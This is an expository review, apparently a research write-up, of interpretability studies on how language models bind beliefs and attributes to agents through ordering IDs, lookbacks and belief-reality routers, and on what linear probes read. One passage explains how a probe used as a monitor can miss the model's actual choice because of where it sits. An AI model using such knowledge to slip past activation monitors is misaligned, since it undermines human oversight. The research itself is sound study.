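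Zhou also added ordinal vectors to questions about new lists of four facts. One list begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth. Adding the vector that points from the first fact to the second should change the answer to a question about Petra to "amaranth". Across all shifts, Qwen gave the predicted answer 84.1 percent of the time, Gemma 53.9 percent and Llama 36.2 percent. Random vectors almost never produced the predicted answer. Replacing the activations with those from a real question about the other fact produced it more than 90 percent of the time in all three models, so the average vector misses a lot of what Gemma and Llama use.

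Order of mention accounted for 66 percent of the variation in activations between questions in Qwen, 29 percent in Gemma and 49 percent in Llama. Zhou reports that the person's identity accounted for none, but this result was almost guaranteed because the comparison used averages over one set of names to predict activations for different names. In a more informative comparison that kept the names fixed, the name largely determined the activations in the early layers. In the later layers that Zhou used for his main tests, adding the name to order explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variation.

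"Order of mention" could mean the order of the names or the order of the facts. To separate the two, Zhou used texts in which Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, so that Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96 percent of cases, the activations for a question about someone in such a text were closer to the pattern for the fact's position than to the pattern for the name's position. These models therefore mainly encode the order of facts, at least when they process a question.

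### Three ways to retrieve an attribute

With only two to four facts, a model can go a long way by counting. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that counting becomes unreliable in the middle, where models fall back on two other mechanisms. They distinguish the three with pairs of texts like these:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
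| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers run the model on the second text and copy the activations at the last token into a run on the original. They do this at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer, when the activations contain whatever it will use to find the answer but not the answer itself. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

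| Mechanism | What the copied activations specify | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | Pie |

If the copied activations had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

The positional mechanism retrieves the answer by order, as in the work on ordering IDs. The lexical mechanism retrieves it from the pair that contains the name in the question. This works when the answer comes after the name, because tokens can attend to earlier tokens, so the activations at "ale" can include information about Ann.

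The answer to "Who loves ale?" comes before "ale" in the text, so the activations at "Ann" can't contain anything about ale. The model seems to solve this with the reflexive mechanism, in which it stores a pointer to "Ann" when it processes "ale". When the question mentions ale, the model can retrieve the pointer and follow it back to "Ann".

In the reflexive case, the copied activations did not yet contain the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed this by changing the answer in the second text to "cod", which doesn't occur in the original. If the copied activations had already held the answer, the model would have answered "cod", but it didn't. It answered "cod" when the researchers copied the activations one layer later.

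In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost completely when it pointed to the start or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many other answers came from groups close to the one it pointed to, so the model still represented the approximate position but did not reliably distinguish neighbouring groups.

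Which of the other mechanisms took over depended on which item the question asked for. Most of the tasks had groups of three, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument. The model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the question asked for the first item in a group, mainly on the lexical one when it asked for the last, and on both when it asked for the middle one. If beliefs work the same way, asking what colour Anna believes the cup is would favour the lexical mechanism, and asking who believes the cup is blue would favour the reflexive one.

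To test whether the three mechanisms together explain the model's behaviour, the researchers fitted a formula that gives each group i a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ varies with the place in the list. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support a single group. Their weights also depend on the place in the list.

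The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version in which the model always follows the exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. The formula fits well, but it describes the model's answers after an intervention that makes the mechanisms point to different groups. In ordinary text they all point to the same group, so a probe trained on such text could rely on any of them.

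### Longer lists and longer texts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the intervention with every list length from 3 to 20 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The positional mechanism worked well at both ends of the list at every length, but it weakened in the middle as the list grew. Similarly, linear probes for a group's position in the list could easily identify the first and last groups from the activations, while the middle groups overlapped more and more. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

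Adding filler between the groups instead weakened the lexical mechanism, and the model relied somewhat more on position even though the positional signal had become less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. So a long story can make binding harder even if it has few characters.

Some models can keep track of far more links than others. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measured how many links a model can recall after distracting text. Pythia models recalled between three and six, and this barely changed from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters reached the highest number the test could measure, so differences in training can matter more than size.

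The stories in the belief studies have two or three characters, well within the range where models bind names to attributes mainly by order. A probe trained on these stories is therefore especially likely to pick up an ordering code.

### A grid of entities and relations

People in a story usually have more than one attribute. Anna may own one cup, want another and have a false belief about a third, so a model has to track the relation as well as the person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied this in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, using short stories about three entities with up to four attributes each. In one story, the entities are a boot, a radio and a chair, and the attributes are where each was made, designed and banned, and where it was exported to.

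They numbered the entities and relations in order of introduction. The radio is entity 2 and "designed in" is relation 2, so Brazil, the country that designed the radio, belongs to cell (2, 2). A linear regression could predict both numbers almost perfectly from the activations at the country's name in a middle layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct, using two to five directions. Plotted along the two main directions, the countries formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

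To test whether the model uses this grid, Dai and colleagues moved an attribute's activations to different points on it, then asked a question whose answer was that attribute. The model gave the attribute the highest score when its activations were in the correct cell, and the score fell gradually as they moved away from that cell. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while equivalent changes in random directions had little effect.

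The relation number reflects more than a count of words. When the researchers shuffled the order of the attributes for the second and third entities, a regression trained on the shuffled stories still explained about 80 percent of the variation in the original numbers, and vice versa. Relations with similar meanings were also close together on the grid. In stories about jobs, for example, "hates being" was closer to "dislikes being" than to "works as".

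A regression trained on stories about one subject often did badly on stories about another, such as people's jobs instead of products. The grid seemed to have moved. Let h₁ be the activations for a given cell in the first kind of story, h₂ those for the same cell in the second kind, and W₁ the regression trained on the first kind. Dai and colleagues added the average difference between the two:

W₁h₁ ≈ W₁(h₂ + Δ), where Δ is the average of h₁ − h₂

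With this correction, the old regression worked much better on the new stories. They conclude that the grid's position depends on the subject, but that the mappings between subjects follow a regular pattern.

The correction may make the grid look more regular than it is. Each cell gets its own Δ, so computing it requires knowing which cell the activations belong to. Adding Δ moves each cell's average to where the regression predicts it, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. Dai and colleagues also found that Δ alone sometimes predicted the cell better than the uncorrected activations did, which suggests that Δ contains some information about the cell's identity. A single Δ that worked for every cell would be stronger evidence that the whole grid shifts.

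Earlier work on binding IDs gives some support for a shared structure. Feng and Steinhardt took the differences between IDs from texts about favourite fruits and inserted them into texts with three people and three capitals. The model answered 80 percent of questions correctly, compared with 88 percent using differences from the capitals texts themselves and 33 percent by chance. Differences from texts about coloured shapes gave 71 percent. The differences may have transferred fairly well partly because a shift affecting all IDs equally cancels out when one ID is subtracted from another.

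An ordinary probe, by contrast, applies fixed weights to the activations themselves, so a shift can change its answer even if the model's links are intact. A probe trained on beliefs about colours might confuse Anna and Ben in a story about where they think the keys are. Correcting the shift as Dai and colleagues did would require labelled examples of the new kind of story.

### What a probe for Anna's belief may be reading

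Suppose that in every training story the sentence about Anna's belief comes before the one about Ben's. A probe can then learn to report the colour that carries the mark of the first statement. It will be right about Anna every time, but what it reads is the first-mentioned person's colour. This table compares the two readings:

| Change to the original story | Colour in Anna's belief | Colour in the first belief mentioned |
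|---|---|---|
| None | Blue | Blue |
| Exchange the colours | Red | Red |
| Replace Anna with Carla | No Anna in the story | Blue |
| Put the sentence about Ben first | Blue | Red |

A probe that relies on order still gives the right answer when the colours are exchanged or a new name replaces Anna. Only changing the order distinguishes it from a probe that tracks which name goes with which colour.

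A related control has the same limitation. *Legible Failures* (2026) keeps a list of people and their obligations fixed and asks about each person in turn. A probe that always reports the most recent obligation, or any obligation that occurs in the list, cannot beat chance. Probes beat the baseline in 15 of 16 models, which is good evidence that they read something specific to the person in the question. But each person's position in the list is also fixed, so the probes could be reading the obligation tied to that position, such as "the third person's obligation".

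Putting Anna's belief first in only half of the training stories removes the shortcut, because a probe that reads the first colour will be wrong about her in the other half. The researcher should also vary the number of people who share a belief. If Anna and Ben both believe the cup is blue and Carla believes it is red, Carla is the third person but holds the second distinct belief. Zhou's results suggest the model may represent her belief's position as either second or third, depending on which activations the probe reads.

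A model can also track order relative to the current character. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with a description that implied a trait such as bravery or patience. Probes could read the traits of both the current and the previous character from the activations at the end of each sentence. The directions for "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" were largely unrelated, and neither was specific to a particular character.

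When Bogdan and Lindsey altered the information about Alice stored at the next character's words, the change affected the model's answer to who came after Alice but not its answer to which character was tall. A probe could still find Alice's trait there, even though the model doesn't use that information when asked about the trait.

They found the same arrangement in conversations where the user and the model took turns describing characters. No direction was reserved for what the user had said or for what the model had said. Some directions depended on the speaker, but only in relative terms, such as whether the same speaker had described both an earlier character and the current one. A probe meant to read the user's beliefs could therefore read those of whoever spoke last, and it would seem to work as long as the researcher always applied it at the same point in the conversation.

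## How do language models attach a belief to one agent and one object?

Some language models answer a question about an agent's belief by first working out where in the text the answer is, then fetching it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process from the story to the answer in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. It reports that ordering IDs, which encode order of mention and link names to attributes in simple lists, also link beliefs to agents and objects. In many of the middle layers, the token from which the model produces its answer holds only a reference such as "the drink mentioned second", so a probe for the drink itself may find nothing there.

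### The CausalToM stories

The researchers wrote their own dataset, CausalToM, in which each story has two agents, two objects and two values. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the prompt explains that agents have a belief about a container only if they filled it or saw someone else fill it. If neither agent can see the other, the four possible questions have these answers:

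| Whose belief? | About which container? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Bottle | Beer |
| Bob | Cup | Unknown |
| Carla | Bottle | Unknown |
| Carla | Cup | Coffee |

The model therefore has to match both the agent and the object. If it matched only the object, it would answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes about the cup.

The experiments need pairs of stories that differ in one chosen respect, and existing stories didn't suit them. Prakash and colleagues cite a BigToM story in which someone opens a gate and releases a flood. If the gate stays closed in the second version, the flood later in the story makes no sense. CausalToM avoids this problem by using four fixed templates, which the researchers filled from lists of 103 names, 21 objects and 23 values.

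No character in these stories holds a false belief. Bob either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, so any correct answer other than "unknown" is also what the container actually holds. The experiments are therefore a good test of how the model links a value to an agent and an object, but not of how it separates belief from reality.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash and colleagues call the process they found a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference, such as the ordering ID for "second agent". One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside information that may be useful later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the pointer matches the address, attention brings the payload forward to the later token.

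The matching uses the ordinary machinery of attention. Let r_t be the residual stream at the later token and r_s the residual stream at an earlier one. An attention head computes

q_t = W_Q r_t, k_s = W_K r_s, v_s = W_V r_s

and gives the earlier token a weight proportional to exp(q_t · k_s / √d), where d is the length of the vectors q_t and k_s. It then adds up the vectors v_s of all the earlier tokens according to their weights and, after one more transformation, writes the result into the residual stream at the later token. The pointer contributes to q_t, the address to k_s and the payload to v_s. The pointer and the address need not be identical, as long as their product is large after W_Q and W_K have transformed them.

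Prakash and colleagues suggest that this arrangement is useful because a model processes a story before the question. Working out answers to every possible question in advance would be wasteful. Storing information with an address lets the model find what it needs once it reaches the question.

### From the story to the answer

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers it with two lookbacks in a row.

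The binding lookback finds the position of the right drink. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at the names and containers in the story hold their ordering IDs, which mark Carla as the second agent and the cup as the second object. Copies of these two IDs form an address at the word "coffee" in layers 33 to 38. The payload beside them is coffee's own ordering ID, "second value". The mentions of Carla and the cup in the question supply the pointer, which reaches the final token, the colon after "Answer", by layer 34. The pointer matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves "second value".

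The answer lookback uses this position to retrieve a word. The ID "second value" stays at the final token in layers 34 to 52 and serves as a new pointer. It matches a copy of the same ID at "coffee", and attention retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56. Zhou describes two similar steps for questions about plain facts, in which the question first moves the final token's activations to a fact's address and the model then reads the fact's content from the context.

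### Testing the pointer at the final token

The best evidence for the pointer comes from an experiment in which the model gives an answer that is correct for neither of the two stories involved. The researchers' conference slides, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, illustrate it with this pair:

| | Original story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Bob, bottle, beer | Carla, cup, tea |
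| Second sentence | Carla, cup, coffee | Bob, bottle, water |
| Question | What does Carla believe the cup contains? | What does Carla believe the cup contains? |
| Normal answer | Coffee | Tea |

The researchers copied the final token's activations from a run on the second story into a run on the original, one layer at a time. If the copied activations had no effect, the model would still output "coffee". If they held the answer to the second story, it would output "tea". If they held a pointer to the first drink, it would output "beer", the first drink in the original.

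The model consistently answered "beer" when the copied activations came from layers 34 to 52. When they came from layers after 56, it gave the second story's answer in all 80 cases.

"Beer" does not occur in the second story, so the copied activations can't have contained it. They must have directed the model to a place in the original story. Damage to the activations might occasionally make the model choose the wrong drink, but it would be unlikely to make the model choose "beer" so consistently across nearly 20 layers and then switch to "tea".

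The result also rules out the other two kinds of pointer that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, because only a pointer to a position predicts "beer". Both stories have the same question, so a pointer to whatever goes with "Carla" or "cup" would have led back to "coffee". A pointer to the word "tea" would have matched nothing in the original story.

The pointer could encode "first value" or "first sentence". Beer is the first drink, but it is also in the first sentence and belongs to the first agent, and the order of drinks, sentences and agents always matches in the CausalToM stories. Zhou's finding that other models mainly encode the order of facts makes "first sentence" plausible.

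### Testing the links to agents and objects

To test the binding lookback, the researchers took a story and a copy with the two sentences swapped. They replaced the activations at "beer" in the original with those at "beer" in the copy, and did the same for "coffee". The words stayed where they were, so the answer should change only if the activations also contain references.

In the reordered story, Bob's sentence comes second, so "beer" carries the address for the second agent and the second object. After the replacement, a question about Carla's cup should lead the model to that address, and the model should answer "beer". It did so most reliably when the replacement was made in layers 33 to 38. Replacements in earlier layers didn't have this effect, presumably because the model had not yet copied the references to the drink tokens.

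In another test, Prakash and colleagues changed the ordering IDs at the names and containers but kept the activations at the drinks fixed. The pointer then came from the new IDs and the addresses from the old ones, so the model gave the other agent's drink. This worked in layers 20 to 34. The effect largely disappeared when the activations at the drinks were allowed to change too, as it should if the pointer and the address change together. Feng and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they restored the original answers by exchanging the binding IDs of both the people and the countries.

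The agent and the object also have separate references. When the question concerns one agent and the other agent's container, the correct answer is "unknown". Exchanging only the agents' ordering IDs made the model answer with a drink instead. It is less clear how the model produces "unknown". The algorithm proposed by Prakash and colleagues compares the pointer with both addresses but has no step for when neither matches.

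They also looked for the few directions in the activations that carry each reference. For this they trained a mask that selects directions, and replaced only that part of the activations:

h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o

Here h_o comes from the original story, h_c comes from the second story, and W keeps only the selected directions. For the pointer at the final token, replacing only these directions worked in the same layers as replacing the whole vector. Training selected directions that produced the predicted answer, so the whole-vector results are stronger evidence because they involved no such selection.

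### When one agent can see another

Some CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe Bob's. Bob then knows about the coffee in the cup, while Carla still has no belief about the bottle. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback.

On this account, the model creates a reference, the visibility ID, for the sentence about who can see whom. The address stays at that sentence, and the pointer goes to the tokens after it, including the question. When the two match, the payload gives the model access to what the other agent did.

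One test uses a story in which Karen can't see Max fill a jar with coffee. Asked what Karen believes the jar contains, the model answers "unknown". The researchers copied activations from another story in which one agent can see the other, which should change the answer to "coffee". Whether it did depended on the tokens and the layer:

| Tokens with copied activations | Layers in which the answer changed |
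|---|---|
| The sentences about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Copying at only one of the two places didn't work between layers 24 and 31. Prakash and colleagues think this is because the pointer then comes from one story and the address from the other, so the two don't match.

This evidence is weaker than the "beer" result, because the same gap would appear if the model used no pointer and gradually moved the information forward over these layers. Part of the information would then be in each place, and replacing either part alone might not be enough. Replacing both should work with or without a pointer.

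Prakash and colleagues do not establish what the payload is, but they suspect it is the ordering ID of the observed agent, which the model could use to look up that agent's drink. They stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then restored its attention one layer at a time. Accuracy stayed low beyond layer 15, by which point the agents' ordering IDs should be in place, so the visibility sentence seems to collect more than these IDs from the earlier text. However, because Bob has only one other agent to observe, the payload could also be a simple signal that he saw everything.

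Testing with a third agent would separate these possibilities, but none of the three models in the study could consistently answer questions about three agents when some could see others, so the researchers couldn't trace how a model succeeds at this task. These failures also suggest that the model's own record of who saw what, which a probe would have to read, may be unreliable in a story with only three people.

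Sahin and colleagues found a related signal in one of the same models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In false-belief stories, 26 attention heads in layers 42 to 46 attended mainly to an object's old location. The researchers computed the average difference between the activations for false-belief and true-belief stories. When they subtracted a multiple of this difference just before these layers, the heads attended more to the object's current location. In true-belief stories, adding the difference had the opposite effect.

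Sahin and colleagues suggest that this signal selects the old or the current value, and that a lookback then retrieves the right token. They caution that with two locations it is hard to distinguish a pointer from a general bias in where the attention heads attend.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that changing which painter an observer had seen changed the belief the model attributed to the observer in 99 percent of cases, while beliefs that the text stated outright hardly depended on who saw what. The story about Anna and Ben states both beliefs outright, so the model doesn't need to work out what they saw, but it still has to find the colour that goes with Anna.

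### Other models and other stories

Prakash and colleagues studied only models that were right more than 80 percent of the time both with and without visibility statements. Many others fell short, especially when the story said who could see whom:

| Model | Correct, no visibility (%) | Correct, visibility stated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3 | 97.0 |
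| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2 | 91.2 |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 81.4 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2 | 31.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.7 | 38.8 |

Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly before the intervention. The results therefore show how capable models succeed on short, regular stories. A model that links coffee to Bob by mistake might use the same lookbacks with a wrong reference, or a different mechanism.

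Within these limits the results replicate well. The researchers replaced whole vectors in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saw the same behavior, but they didn't test smaller sets of directions in these models. Qwen also used the binding and answer lookbacks in stories with three agents, three objects and three values, as long as no agent could see another.

These stories also suit a positional pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the experiments cover only two or three groups of items, and that the correct answer is always the last item in a group. They found that position is less reliable in longer lists.

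Prakash and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, which does include false beliefs. In one case, the correct answer was "almond milk", the second of the story's two kinds of milk. They copied in the final token's activations from an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", was the first of two possibilities. Copying them in layers 33 to 51 changed the answer to "oat milk", the first kind of milk. Copying them after layer 59 changed it to "thrilling plot".

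This result extends the pointer to more natural stories, but not the full account of binding, because BigToM's structure didn't allow the researchers to repeat all their tests. The first kind of milk is also the pitcher's old content, so the pointer could mean "the old value" rather than "the first value". Sahin and colleagues had the same difficulty with their stories, so they separated the two meanings in short Python programs. In those programs, the signal in Qwen's middle layers tracked whether a copy was out of date much more closely than it tracked the answer's position.

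For probes, the most important difference between CausalToM and BigToM is that the answer pointer appeared in very different directions, though in similar layers. A linear probe trained to read the pointer on CausalToM might therefore fail on BigToM.

### What a probe could read at each layer and token

The lookback account predicts that the same probe design will give very different results at different layers. For the question about Carla's cup in the original story, the final token should contain the following:

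| Layers | Reference or value at the final token | What a probe could read |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 34 | Second agent, second object | Which agent and object the question concerns |
| 34 to 52 | Second value | The position of the answer |
| 52 to 56 | The model is fetching the value | A mixture of position and answer |
| After 56 | Coffee | The answer |

A probe trained to name the drink could fail at layer 45 and succeed at layer 60, even though the model has already located the right drink by layer 45. If coffee always came second in the training stories, the probe could seem to succeed at layer 45 by translating "second" into "coffee". By layer 60, the probe may provide little information beyond the model's upcoming output.

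The table lists the information that the interventions show the model uses. The final token may also hold other information, such as which drinks occur in the story, and a probe could use that to score above chance in the middle layers.

Results from probes trained on other tasks are consistent with this. In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025), linear probes at the final token predicted where in the text the answer was. Their accuracy peaked before the last layer in all 42 combinations of model and task, and in 35 of them the peak was between one third and two thirds of the way through the network. On one retrieval task, average accuracy for transformers fell from a peak of 94.2 percent to 78.3 percent at the last layer.

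Probes for the answer's content do best in later layers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used texts in which people put objects into seven boxes, remove them and move them around. The model then has to list the contents of one box. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the final token read that box's contents best around the last layers.

Probes could read little about the other boxes. They could tell whether an object mentioned in the text was in the box in question with nearly 90 percent accuracy (chance is 50 percent). Probes that had to identify which box each object was in stayed below 30 percent (chance is about 12 percent). If beliefs work the same way, the activations at the end of a question about Carla are a poor place to look for Bob's belief.

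Tang and colleagues also probed for the contents of boxes at earlier tokens, where the text describes a change to a box. These probes found 29 percent of the objects in the box, and only 13 percent of their predicted objects were actually in it. At the final token, the figures were 63 and 57 percent. The model seems to gather the contents only once it reaches the question, so if a text has no question, the complete contents may not be available at any token.

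That search could have missed the kind of reference used in a lookback, because it used only the last layer and looked for complete contents. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the addresses are at the values themselves in layers 33 to 38. At "coffee", a probe could read the drink and that it belongs to the second agent and the second object. To identify the second agent as Carla, the probe would also need the ordering ID at her name.

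## Where do models keep what an agent believes apart from what is true?

When a text says that Anna believes a cup is blue but the cup is really red, a capable language model answers "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup. It seems to store both colours in the same way and to choose between them only when it reaches the question. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* traces this choice to two small subspaces of the activations. The value slot, at the colour word, holds the colour, and the router, at the question, selects whether the model answers with the believed colour or the true one. A probe that reads only the value slot can therefore identify a colour without showing whether anyone believes it.

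### Texts with a false belief

Unlike the CausalToM stories, most texts in this study give one agent a false belief, here about an object's colour. The text states the belief and the true colour, in random order, and then breaks off in one of three ways:

| Unfinished sentence | Colour it calls for |
|---|---|
| Anna thinks the cup is | Blue, the believed colour |
| In fact the cup is | Red, the true colour |
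| The cup is | Not specified, but models usually give the true colour |

The main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Most were base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and these tended to repeat the colour they had read last. Each text therefore came after a few completed examples, which used different verbs and sentence patterns so the models couldn't succeed by copying them. With these examples, the models completed the sentence about Anna's belief correctly 82 to 100 percent of the time and gave the true colour instead in at most 3 percent of cases.

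The researchers found the subspaces with distributed alignment search. Like the mask that Prakash and colleagues trained, it learns which directions to copy from one run into another, usually eight in this case. It adjusts the directions until the copied part makes the model answer with the second text's colour as often as possible. The researchers then tested the subspaces on texts that the search had not used.

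### Stated and inferred beliefs share a value slot

An asserted belief is one the text states, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue." With a derived belief, the model has to infer what the agent believes from what the agent saw. For example, if Anna paints a cup blue, Ben then paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it, Carol should think the cup is blue.

The researchers learned a subspace for each kind of belief and used it to change answers about the other kind. Their transfer score is the share of a subspace's effect on its own kind of answer that carries over to the other kind. A score of 1 means the whole effect carries over, and 0 means the subspace does no better than a random one.

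In base models, transfer between asserted and derived beliefs ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subspace for derived beliefs still controlled asserted ones well (0.89), but transfer in the other direction fell to 0.47. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning adds something to the representation of derived beliefs that asserted beliefs lack. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct didn't show this difference.

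They conclude that both kinds of belief fill the same value slot, but this slot may simply encode which colour word is at the token. If so, we would expect the two learned subspaces to share about three dimensions, as they did, because the texts used four colours and the differences between four points span at most three dimensions.

An agent's stated belief can also conflict with what the agent later sees. In one test of GPT-4o mini, the text stated an agent's belief about an object's colour and then described someone painting the object another colour. If the agent saw this happen, the model gave the new colour in 91 percent of cases. If the agent didn't see it, the model gave the stated colour in 84 percent. When the text repeated the stated belief after the agent had seen the change, the model always gave the stated colour. The test measured only the model's answers, so it can't show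 how the activations change when one belief replaces another.

### The slot carries no mark of belief

If the value slot were specific to beliefs, a subspace that controls answers about Anna's belief should have little effect on answers about the real cup. In fact it controlled both almost equally well:

| Model | Transfer between belief and reality |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 |
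| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 |

The effect carried over from belief to reality and from reality to belief. In Qwen2.5-7B it held at five layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network, and in the 14B version it also held for materials instead of colours. The 7B results are less secure, because that model answered accurately enough in only one of five samples of texts, while the 14B model did so in all five.

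The "slot" is a set of directions shared by the two colour words in each text, rather than a single container. Each word has its own activations, in which these directions encode blue at "blue" and red at "red". They do not encode, at either word, that blue is what Anna believes and red is what is true.

### Separate routers select belief or reality

The model must still choose between the two colours, and the researchers located this choice at the end of the question. As in the experiment where Llama answered "beer", the predicted answer in their test comes from the original text, not the copied activations.

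Suppose the original text describes Anna's cup and ends with "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red". A second text, called the anchor, says that someone believes a bowl is green. The researchers copy a small part of the anchor's activations into the final token of the original text. The mismatched colour makes it possible to tell what the copied part does:

| Effect of the copied part | Predicted answer |
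|---|---|
| None | Red |
| It brings over the anchor's colour | Green |
| It selects the believed colour | Blue |

In every case, the models answered with the believed colour from the original text, not the anchor's colour. An anchor about reality had the opposite effect, changing how the models completed "Anna thinks the cup is" from the believed colour to the true one, also in every case. The researchers call the copied part a router.

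Belief and reality have different routers, which are not simply two settings of a single switch. To measure how much one can do the other's job, the researchers calculated

leakage = (effect of the wrong router − random effect) / (effect of the right router − random effect)

where the random effect comes from a random subspace of the same size. In Qwen2.5-14B, the belief router produced 0.16 of the reality router's effect, while the reality router produced only 0.01 of the belief router's. Leakage was at most 0.01 in Mistral and OLMo-2. It reached 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, still below the limit of 0.30 that the researchers had set before they tested Mistral and OLMo-2.

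A search for directions that change the answer can find some that the model doesn't normally use. The researchers therefore also removed each router from an otherwise normal run, by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along its directions. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | Question about | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Belief | 0.956 | 0.000 |
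| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Belief | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 0.77 | 0.02 |

Removing the correct router moved the answers towards the other colour in the text, so the models could still retrieve a colour but could no longer select the right one. Removing the wrong router or a random subspace had almost no effect. This is good evidence that these two models use the routers in ordinary processing. The researchers did not run this test on the value slot.

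As a control, a belief anchor was copied into questions that already ask about a belief. This should change nothing, but it disrupted some of Qwen's answers. In Mistral, the answer stayed the same 66.7 percent of the time with the router and 63.3 percent with a random subspace, so the test was uninformative. The researchers think the copied activations differ slightly from any that these questions normally produce. The anchor may therefore change more than the choice between belief and reality, although the main results are clear.

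### A perfect probe beside an unmarked slot

The slot does not mark belief, but a linear probe on the same tokens could identify belief perfectly. The researchers trained the probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations at each colour word to predict whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 1.000 in every layer from 1 to 28. They kept related texts together in either the training or the test data, which guards against the memorisation that could have affected the BigToM probes. With shuffled labels, accuracy was close to chance.

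Both findings can be true because a vector has room for both kinds of information. As a rough sketch, the activations at "blue" are

h = (which colour) + (which sentence) + everything else

The slot contains the colour, and copying its contents changes the model's answer in the same way whichever sentence the colour word is in. A linear probe can use any direction in the activations, so it can read whether the colour is a belief even if that information is entirely outside the slot. The directions that determine which colour the model gives don't label "blue" as a belief, though a researcher who found this probe first might conclude that the model stores it as one.

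The perfect score may also have little to do with belief. The probe already succeeds at layer 1, and a single step of attention can carry information from "believes" to "blue" later in the same sentence. A probe that detects "believes", or "In reality" in the other sentence, would score just as well.

Beliefs that the model has to derive from what an agent saw would be a harder test. The sentence that says what Carol saw comes after the one in which Anna paints the cup blue, so the activations at "blue" can't encode that Carol will believe the cup is blue. A probe for Carol's belief has to read a later token.

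The model may still use the information the probe reads. To complete "Anna thinks the cup is", it has to choose "blue" over "red", so something must distinguish the two. In a lookback, the mark of the belief sentence could be part of the address, the colour could be the payload, and the router could be part of the pointer. The researchers think the router may be close to the pointer, but say that confirming this would require intervening on the vectors that attention compares.

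A more direct test would swap the probe's directions between "blue" and "red". If these directions are part of the address, the model should then give the true colour for Anna and the believed colour for the cup. The researchers intervened on the slot and the routers but not on these directions, so their role is still unknown.

When a probe is used as a monitor, its position matters as much as its accuracy, because the router acts at the question, after the word "blue". If the router selects the wrong colour there, the model will answer "red" about Anna, while a probe at "blue" will still correctly classify the word as coming from a sentence about belief.

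### Other information that a model holds but does not use

Models can also give a wrong answer while their activations contain the right one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B texts that assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with hundreds of filler tokens after each, then asked for the first key's value. When the model chose the wrong word, a linear probe on the last layer found the right one 74 percent of the time. Karim and colleagues put chance at about 2 percent, because the words came from a list of roughly 50.

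They describe the gap with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If V is the correct value, H the activations and Y the model's choice, the share of the available information that the model uses is

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

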